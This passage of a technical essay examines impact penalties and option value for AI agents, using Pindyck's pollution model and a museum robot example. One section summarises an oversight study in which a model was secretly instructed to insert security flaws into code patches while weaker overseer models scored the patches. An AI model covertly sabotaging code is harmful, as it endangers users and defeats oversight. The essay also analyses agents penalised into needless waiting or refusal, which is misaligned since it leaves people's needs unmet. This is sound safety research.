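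The definition also needs a scale for how bad a shortfall is. This comes from the orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, for example, it could be the value of a world of random blocks instead of the city a player had built. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $k$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - k\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp})$$

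In the grid model, $V^{\perp}$ is 0. Suppose an agent keeps the world exactly as it found it, so that people can't improve it. Its performance is 4.1, which is catastrophic to degree 0.47, but a starting-state baseline would not penalize it.

The definition therefore counts delays that the agent imposes on people, but not losses they would have suffered without the agent. Best-case value, the usual reference point in reinforcement learning theory, would count every loss that some policy could have prevented. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* rejects it because an agent can fall short of the best possible outcome and still do good. The baseline value would be hard to use in a training penalty, though, because calculating it requires the designer's true preferences.

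### Adjusting caution during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep a cautious default action but replace the fixed λ with one that changes as the agent works. In their method, several weaker overseers score the actions that a stronger agent is considering. The penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is the total difference between its scores and those of the default action, $a_0$:

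$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Here $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. The controller then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the result was, and adjusts λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

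The designer chooses the target loss rate $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\eta$ = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.27, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions therefore offset the increase in λ from one harmful action, which keeps the loss rate near one in ten.

The method comes with a guarantee. Adding up all the adjustments shows that the average loss after step $t$ is $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. If the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from the default, there is some level $\bar\lambda$ above which the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss, so λ then falls. It can't rise above $\bar\lambda + \eta$ as long as it starts below that level, and the average loss is therefore at most

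$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

The second term shrinks toward zero over time. The guarantee makes no assumption about which situations the agent will face.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue. When writing the most thorough patch, it had a 50% chance of being given a secret instruction to add a security flaw. It was never given such an instruction for the quickest patch, which served as the default. Ten overseers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch. They saw only the patch, the issue and four random files from the project.

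| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates were close to the targets, but with a 5% target the agent solved only about half as many issues as it did without oversight. When the chance of sabotage rose suddenly from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of flawed patches with a 5% target was still only 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

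Another experiment compared the calibrated method with a fixed λ of 0.2. An agent crossed a grid where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and entering an occupied square counted as harm. In 70 winter steps, the agent with a fixed λ visited 19 squares and waited up to 33 steps in a row, while the calibrated agent visited 36 squares and waited at most 12 steps in a row. The calibrated agent did more harm in winter (55 versus 19) but less in summer (61 versus 88). When the two methods had almost the same overall rate of harm, the calibrated agent earned more reward (70 versus 62).

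Calibration can therefore reduce needless waiting, but it accounts for delay only through lost task reward. Always using the default patch left 88% of the software issues unsolved, yet the loss was zero. In a simpler version of the test, where the default was to defer, the agent deferred on two thirds of the issues with a 5% target. Leaving one of those issues open would not have counted as a loss even if it had been a security hole that attackers were already using.

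A test with text-based adventure games used a default closer to what the museum robot needs. The games had no do-nothing action, so the default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, even when every action harmed someone. The loss counted only violations above that minimum. In one game, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. But the 13 types of violation, such as stealing and deception, mostly describe things a player does, so letting someone else come to harm would often not count.

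If designers included the damage from waiting in the loss, the controller would respond in the wrong direction. Suppose waiting causes a loss 30% of the time, acting causes one 10% of the time, and the target is 5%. Losses are above the target from the start, so λ rises until the agent always waits. Losses then become more frequent, so λ keeps rising and the average loss approaches 30%. The guarantee no longer applies because the default is not harmless.

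Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing a harmless default can be difficult, and that a method for controlling long-run rates is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. In the museum, λ would change only after the water had ruined the painting. λ would then increase, making the robot even less likely to break a seal next time.

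## Do the economists' solutions carry over to penalised agents?

The economists' basic comparison carries over, because an agent can also weigh what it loses by acting now against what it loses by waiting. The figures are harder to transfer. Economists start with an estimate of what each loss is worth, while designers use impact penalties largely because they lack such estimates. An impact penalty also works like an extra sunk cost of acting, and even a small penalty can make an agent wait when it should act.

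### Adding a penalty to Pindyck's model

Suppose an agent decides on the government's pollution policy, and its task reward counts every cost and benefit in Pindyck's two-period model, in dollars. If pollution decays at 1% a year, acting now is better than waiting by \$0.162 billion. The designers add an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, which penalizes the agent for adopting the policy but not for waiting. The calculations for penalized agents that follow extend Pindyck's model and do not come from the literature.

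Let $P$ be the present value of the penalty at the time of adoption. An agent that acts now pays $K + P$ for certain. If it waits, it pays that amount only after bad news, and ten years later. The opportunity cost of acting now is therefore

$$F_C = (K+P)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-rT}\right) = 0.665\,(K+P)$$

The opportunity benefit, $F_B$, stays at \$1.492 billion. Once the penalty $P$ is above \$0.244 billion, about an eighth of the cost of the policy, $F_C$ exceeds $F_B$ and the agent waits. If the agent pays this penalty in equal amounts each year for as long as the policy lasts, it comes to only about \$9.8 million a year, compared with the \$120 million of damage done by a year of emissions.

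Waiting is a mistake here only if $K$ already includes every real cost of the policy. If the designers had overlooked side effects costing \$0.3 billion, a penalty of \$0.3 billion would correct the omission and the agent would be right to wait. But a reachability penalty depends on which states the agent can still reach, so it would match the missing cost only by chance.

The example also assumes a favourable case, in which the agent's reward includes the damage from waiting. A museum robot rewarded only for dusting has an $F_B$ of zero, so any cost of acting makes it wait, even without a penalty.

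For an agent that doesn't plan ahead, a penalty can substitute for the option value of waiting. In Pindyck's model where the government can act at any time, it should wait, under his main figures, until a policy's benefits are twice its cost $K$. An agent that compares acting now only with never acting would adopt the policy as soon as the benefits exceeded $K + P$, where $P$ is the penalty, so a penalty equal to $K$ would give it the right threshold. If the yearly uncertainty about damage rose from 20% to 40%, the right penalty would be about 2.7 times $K$.

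An agent that does plan ahead already allows for the option value. It applies the same factor of two to the penalty, so each extra dollar of penalty makes it wait for two more dollars of benefits. With a penalty equal to the cost $K$, it would wait until the benefits reached $4K$. Designers who make an agent better at planning without lowering $\lambda$ could therefore make it far too cautious.

### Charging for waiting as well

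The obvious repair is to penalize waiting too. With $P$ at \$1 billion, the agent in the example prefers waiting by \$0.503 billion, so the designers would have to penalize waiting by slightly more than that to restore the right choice. If this penalty is too large, the agent will act when it should wait. The table shows this for two decay rates, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Charges | Pollution decays at 1% | Pollution decays at 2% |
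|---|---|---|
| None (the right choice) | Act, by 0.162 | Wait, by 0.087 |
| 1.0 for acting | Wait, by 0.503 | Wait, by 0.751 |
| 1.0 for acting, 0.6 for waiting | Act, by 0.097 | Wait, by 0.151 |
| 1.0 for acting, 0.9 for waiting | Act, by 0.397 | Act, by 0.149 |

Any charge for waiting between 0.503 and 0.751 gives the right choice in both columns. A charge of $0.665P$ would restore the original margins exactly, but only by cancelling the penalty's effect on the choice between acting and waiting, which the designers could also do by dropping both charges. A two-sided penalty is useful only if the charges reflect real losses that the task reward leaves out, and the designers need some idea of the size of those losses to set the charges.

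Penalising the agent for waiting also brings back interference. If the penalty covers every permanent loss the agent could have prevented, the agent has a reason to take the customer's sushi off the belt. Counting people's options instead of the agent's own doesn't entirely solve this. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that tries to increase people's power, roughly the range of goals they can achieve. The agent can offer someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it would remove almost all the others. The agent therefore offers the pill only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to take it.

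Most people would probably approve of that decision, but an agent could use the same reasoning to hide a box of letters from an owner who wants to throw them away. A penalty for lost options gives the agent the most reason to interfere when someone is about to make an irreversible choice, even if that choice is nobody else's business.

### Penalties the agent can stop paying

In Pindyck's model, the government may do better to act now if it can recover enough of the cost later. An agent's penalty can also be recoverable, depending on the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty stops when the agent undoes the effect. The stepwise baseline that Krakovna and colleagues describe penalises the agent once for each change, and the agent can never recover that penalty.

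Suppose the government can recover 90% of $K$ by cancelling the policy in year ten, and pollution decays at 1% a year. Acting now is then right by \$0.263 billion. Suppose also that the deviation depends only on whether the policy is in force. The penalty that makes the agent wait by mistake is:

| How the agent pays | Smallest penalty that makes it wait |
|---|---|
| Each year, until it cancels the policy | \$0.797 billion |
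| Once, when it adopts the policy | \$0.395 billion |
| When it adopts the policy and again if it cancels | \$0.263 billion |

An agent that is penalised each year can act now, cancel after good news and avoid the rest of the penalty. Acting early adds only the first ten years of penalties, which are 33% of $P$. If the agent is penalised once, acting early adds 66.5% of $P$, and if it may also be penalised for cancelling, acting early adds the whole of $P$. A stepwise penalty with an absolute difference can penalise both acting and cancelling, as it did when the agent opened and then closed the front door.

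A recoverable penalty has its own drawback, because it can lead the agent to undo a useful policy. Suppose the government could recover only 60% of $K$, or \$1.2 billion. It would keep the policy even after good news, because cancelling would let emissions resume and do \$1.5 billion of damage. Cancelling would also save the agent the rest of its penalty, so the agent would cancel if $P$ were above \$0.3 billion. This is harmful offsetting, as when an agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline makes the agent less reluctant to act but more likely to undo something useful, and the stepwise baseline does the opposite.

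For agents that use software, the recoverable share depends mostly on the tools. Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent has taken a step it can compensate for but not undo, and that step conflicts with a new request, no planning method can avoid the need to compensate. If 90% of the steps in a task don't need compensation, a 20-step run will contain at least two that do, on average. They recommend changing the tools, for example by adding functions that compensate for earlier actions, or leaving irreversible steps until late in the task. Better tools would help whether the agent acts or waits, but delaying irreversible steps helps only if nothing is lost in the meantime.

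### Losses that nobody would want to reverse

In the economic models, irreversibility affects today's decision only if someone might later want to undo more than they can, and how much more also matters. In Pindyck's version with partial emissions cuts, for example, if each ton turns out to do \$40 of damage a year, the government would ideally cut emissions to minus 16,667 tons a year, which would mean removing pollution from the environment. It can't go below zero, but this limit reduces its net gain by only \$6 million out of \$2 billion.

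Relative reachability with equal weights has no such condition. Each state that the agent can no longer reach counts in full, even if nobody would ever want to return to it. Unequal weights could fix this. If designers gave almost no weight to states in which an eradicated disease has returned, an agent could eradicate the disease with almost no penalty. But to choose such weights, the designers would have to know which losses people will not regret, and they had hoped not to need that knowledge.

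### The closest existing work

No published work appears to apply two-sided option value to an agent with an impact penalty. In the closest work, *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which the agent learns more over time but also loses opportunities. They treat ending the current stage and moving on to the next as an action like any other.

Some of the agent's options expire at the end of the stage, and others remain available. For the options that remain, Liu and colleagues compare three values:

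- $J_{\text{now}}$ is the value of choosing and acting now.
- $J_{\text{delay}}$ is the value of choosing now but acting in the next stage.
- $J_{\text{adapt}}$ is the value of waiting for the news, then choosing and acting.

The information gain is $J_{\text{adapt}} - J_{\text{delay}}$, and the loss from delay is $J_{\text{now}} - J_{\text{delay}}$. If the information gain is at least as large as the largest possible loss from delay, the agent can leave these options for later and consider only the ones about to expire, which include ending the stage. If the loss might exceed the gain, the agent has to compare the options individually.

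Pindyck's model fits this scheme exactly. In his base case, the information gain is \$0.251 billion and the loss from delay is \$0.165 billion, so the government should wait. With slower decay, the gain is \$0.168 billion and the loss is \$0.330 billion, so it should act. Adding a \$1 billion penalty for acting to the slower-decay case raises the gain to \$0.503 billion and reduces the loss to zero. The agent overestimates the value of more information and sees no loss from delay, although the penalty changes neither the pollution nor what anyone will learn about it.

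Liu and colleagues tested their method on several problems, including stock ordering. A shop could order from a cheap supplier before a demand forecast was updated, or from a more expensive supplier before or after the update. When late orders had no surcharge, an agent that left the expensive supplier until after the update did better than one that could use it at either time. In the exact solution, always waiting became a mistake once the surcharge reached about 0.54 per unit, when some early orders from the expensive supplier became worthwhile.

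With a surcharge of 1, a trained agent that always waited earned more than an unrestricted one, even though the rule excluded some of the best orders. Having fewer choices probably made the problem easier to learn. At higher surcharges, the unrestricted agent did better. A simple rule to wait can therefore help an agent that learns imperfectly, as long as the surcharge is low. These experiments had known rewards and no impact penalty, so they do not show what an agent should do when nobody has put a value on the losses.

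Other recent work mainly uses the theory to argue for holding back. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites Arrow and Fisher, along with Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment, to argue that AI systems that maximize expected value will commit too early when their actions are irreversible. One of Li's examples is a doctor who starts a patient on chemotherapy, but a tumour can spread while the doctor waits, so both treating and waiting can cause irreversible loss. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) also argues that agents should abstain more often because many of their actions are hard to reverse. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies option theory to companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, which is a question about when to invest rather than what to reward an agent for.

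Some systems do assign a loss to not acting. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), an agent that relies on stored memories can proceed, abstain and take a fixed loss, or take a loss to get more information. It proceeds only if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if that expected loss and the probability of harm are also below fixed limits. Suppose breaking the museum's wax seal would cause a loss of 20, letting the water in would cause an average loss of 80, and the limit on expected loss is 10. Without further information, the agent would abstain and lose 80 to avoid losing 20. A fixed limit on harm from acting can therefore override a correct comparison of the two losses.

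*CASEL* (2026) gives an agent more choices, including checking an action, trying it in a sandbox and asking for approval. It estimates the expected loss by multiplying the probability that an action is wrong by the damage it would then do. This estimate omits the damage from not taking a correct action.

### Who learns while the agent waits?

Waiting has an option value only if it brings news that could change the decision. In Pindyck's model, the news always arrives in year ten. Suppose instead that the news might not arrive, in which case the government acts in year ten on its original estimate. Waiting is then better in the base case only if the probability of news is above about 66%. An impact penalty, however, is the same whether or not anyone is studying the problem.

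The information must also arrive early enough to act on. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that can switch plans partway through a task. The ability to switch helps only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes what it should do next. A robot gains nothing by keeping its options open if it will learn how fast the water is rising only when the painting is wet.

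*Let it Cook* (2026) describes agents that choose how long to wait, for example while soup cooks, and switch off their sensors in the meantime. Their objective favours waiting as much as possible without doing the task worse. That makes sense for cooking soup, but an agent guarding a storeroom would not notice a leak while its sensors were off.

Companies deciding when to adopt AI face a similar problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. A company that waits can see how the technology improves, but it learns nothing about how well the technology would work in its own organization. A pilot costs something, but the company learns this and can still choose full deployment later. Under a penalty that counts only permanent losses, the museum robot could likewise look at the leak before deciding about the seal.

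Waiting is even less informative when the designers are unsure what they want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calls this specification uncertainty. The designers could describe their preferences in principle but have not spent enough time doing so. Observation can reduce uncertainty about the world, such as uncertainty about Pindyck's $\theta$, whose value his government learns by year ten. But watching the storeroom won't reveal whether the painting matters more than the seal, so someone has to think about it or ask the owners.

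### When other people might act

Pindyck's government decides for the whole of society and counts every cost and benefit, but an agent shares the world with people who may deal with the problem themselves. Suppose that if the agent waits, there is an even chance that other people will adopt the pollution policy at once, and that otherwise they will leave the decision to the agent. Society benefits equally whoever acts, but the agent is penalised only for its own actions.

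In the case with slow decay, the penalty that makes the agent wait then falls from \$0.244 billion to \$0.097 billion. The agent has a new reason to wait, because others may solve the problem at no penalty to the agent. Waiting is still a mistake on average, since half the time nobody else acts. If several agents have the same penalty, each may wait for another to close the valve.

Leaving a problem to others is sometimes right, though. If the curator is already on her way with a key, a robot that breaks the seal destroys it unnecessarily. To decide well, the agent has to predict what people will do and whether they will be in time, which a government that makes the decision alone doesn't have to do.

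### Putting losses in the same units

Pindyck can subtract $F_B$ from $F_C$ because both are in dollars. He does not know the future value of $\theta$, but he knows its possible values, their probabilities and the damage each would do. An agent's task reward and its impact penalty, however, have no common unit. Lindner and colleagues note that $\lambda$ usually has to serve as a conversion rate between them. They also quote Turner and colleagues' suggestion that $\lambda$ expresses how far the designers distrust the task reward. One number can hardly serve both purposes, because if the designers changed the units of the reward from dollars to cents, $\lambda$ would have to be a hundred times larger, even though they would trust the reward just as much as before.

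Distrust of the reward is also a poor reason to favour waiting, because the designers may have overestimated the value of the task or forgotten to mention the painting. In Pindyck's model, uncertainty about damage can favour either choice, depending on what the government would regret, whereas raising $\lambda$ under an inaction baseline can only move the agent toward doing nothing.

Where designers can measure outcomes, they can avoid part of this problem. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward for action $a$ as

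$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{HR}(X_t; a, a')$$

Here $Y_t$ is the measured outcome, such as a patient's health, and $X_t$ describes the patient's current condition. $\mathrm{HR}$ is the rate of harm compared with a reference action $a'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that harm counts. If the reference is to withhold treatment, withholding it has a harm rate of zero. The penalty makes the agent more cautious, but if an untreated patient gets worse, $Y_t$ still falls, so the agent has a reason to treat her. This works in a hospital because doctors record how untreated patients fare. It would not work for the dusting robot, which had no measure of the painting's condition.

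Another approach ranks the agent's aims instead of converting them into the same units. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, the agent first rules out actions that would be unacceptable to those in its care, then pursues its own task with the actions that remain. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of task performance. A ranking needs no $\lambda$, but it may fail when both acting and waiting are irreversible. If breaking the seal and ruining the painting are both unacceptable, the agent has no permitted choice, and someone still has to decide which loss is worse.

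### Learning what people will want

Designers could get some of the missing values from people. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback instead of treating all tasks as equally likely. This would not help the painting if combined with their baseline policy, because the method ignores tasks that would be impossible by default.

Without the baseline, learned tasks could do what equal weights cannot, which is to recommend saving the painting and leaving the sushi. In the two-state world, the agent prevents the change if

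$$F(\text{unchanged}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{changed})$$

where each $F$ is the probability that the next task needs the object in that condition. Suppose feedback shows that people want the painting intact 95% of the time and the sushi eaten 95% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent saves the painting, because 0.95 is greater than 0.005. It leaves the sushi alone, because 0.05 is less than 0.095.

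The result depends on the agent being impatient. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side for the sushi falls to 0.0095 and the agent takes the dish. It would leave the dish only if people were at least 100 times as likely to want the sushi eaten as uneaten. A patient agent can keep the dish now and let the customer eat it later, so keeping it seems to lose almost nothing, even though the customer is hungry now. The measure includes the option value of keeping the dish but leaves out most of the loss from delay. Economists warn about this mistake in the opposite case to the redwood forest, where waiting is the harmful choice.

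A better measure would also record how much people lose by waiting for each change. Designers would then need feedback on how soon people want things as well as on what they want. They would also need feedback on losses the agent allowed, such as those from a valve it left open, because people who rate only what the agent does may never mention them.

### Asking before either loss

If the agent does not know which loss is worse, it can ask someone before causing or allowing either. An agent with weights learned from people could ask whenever acting and waiting would both cause a large permanent loss.

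Asking takes time, and the person may be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In each period the person is available with probability $a$ and can answer one question. An agent can search for the answer itself, ask, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The loss from each unfinished task grows with every period of delay.

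An agent with other work to do can do better by asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. The best order for answering questions depends on all the tasks together, so the person can't rank the agents by urgency one at a time. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask.

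In their model, delay costs build up steadily and every answer is correct. A painting can be lost all at once, so the chance of an answer before that moment matters more than the average wait. If the curator is available with probability $a$ in each period and the water is $n$ periods away, that chance is $1-(1-a)^n$, assuming no other questions are waiting. When the leak is 80% likely to reach the painting, the robot should warn her and wait only if this chance is above about 94%, as calculated earlier. The robot therefore needs more than four periods' notice if she is available half the time, and 27 if she is available a tenth of the time.

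The robot could also ask the curator before there is a leak, and she could decide that it may break any seal to save a painting. If water then comes in at night, the robot can act at once on her judgement of what the two objects are worth.
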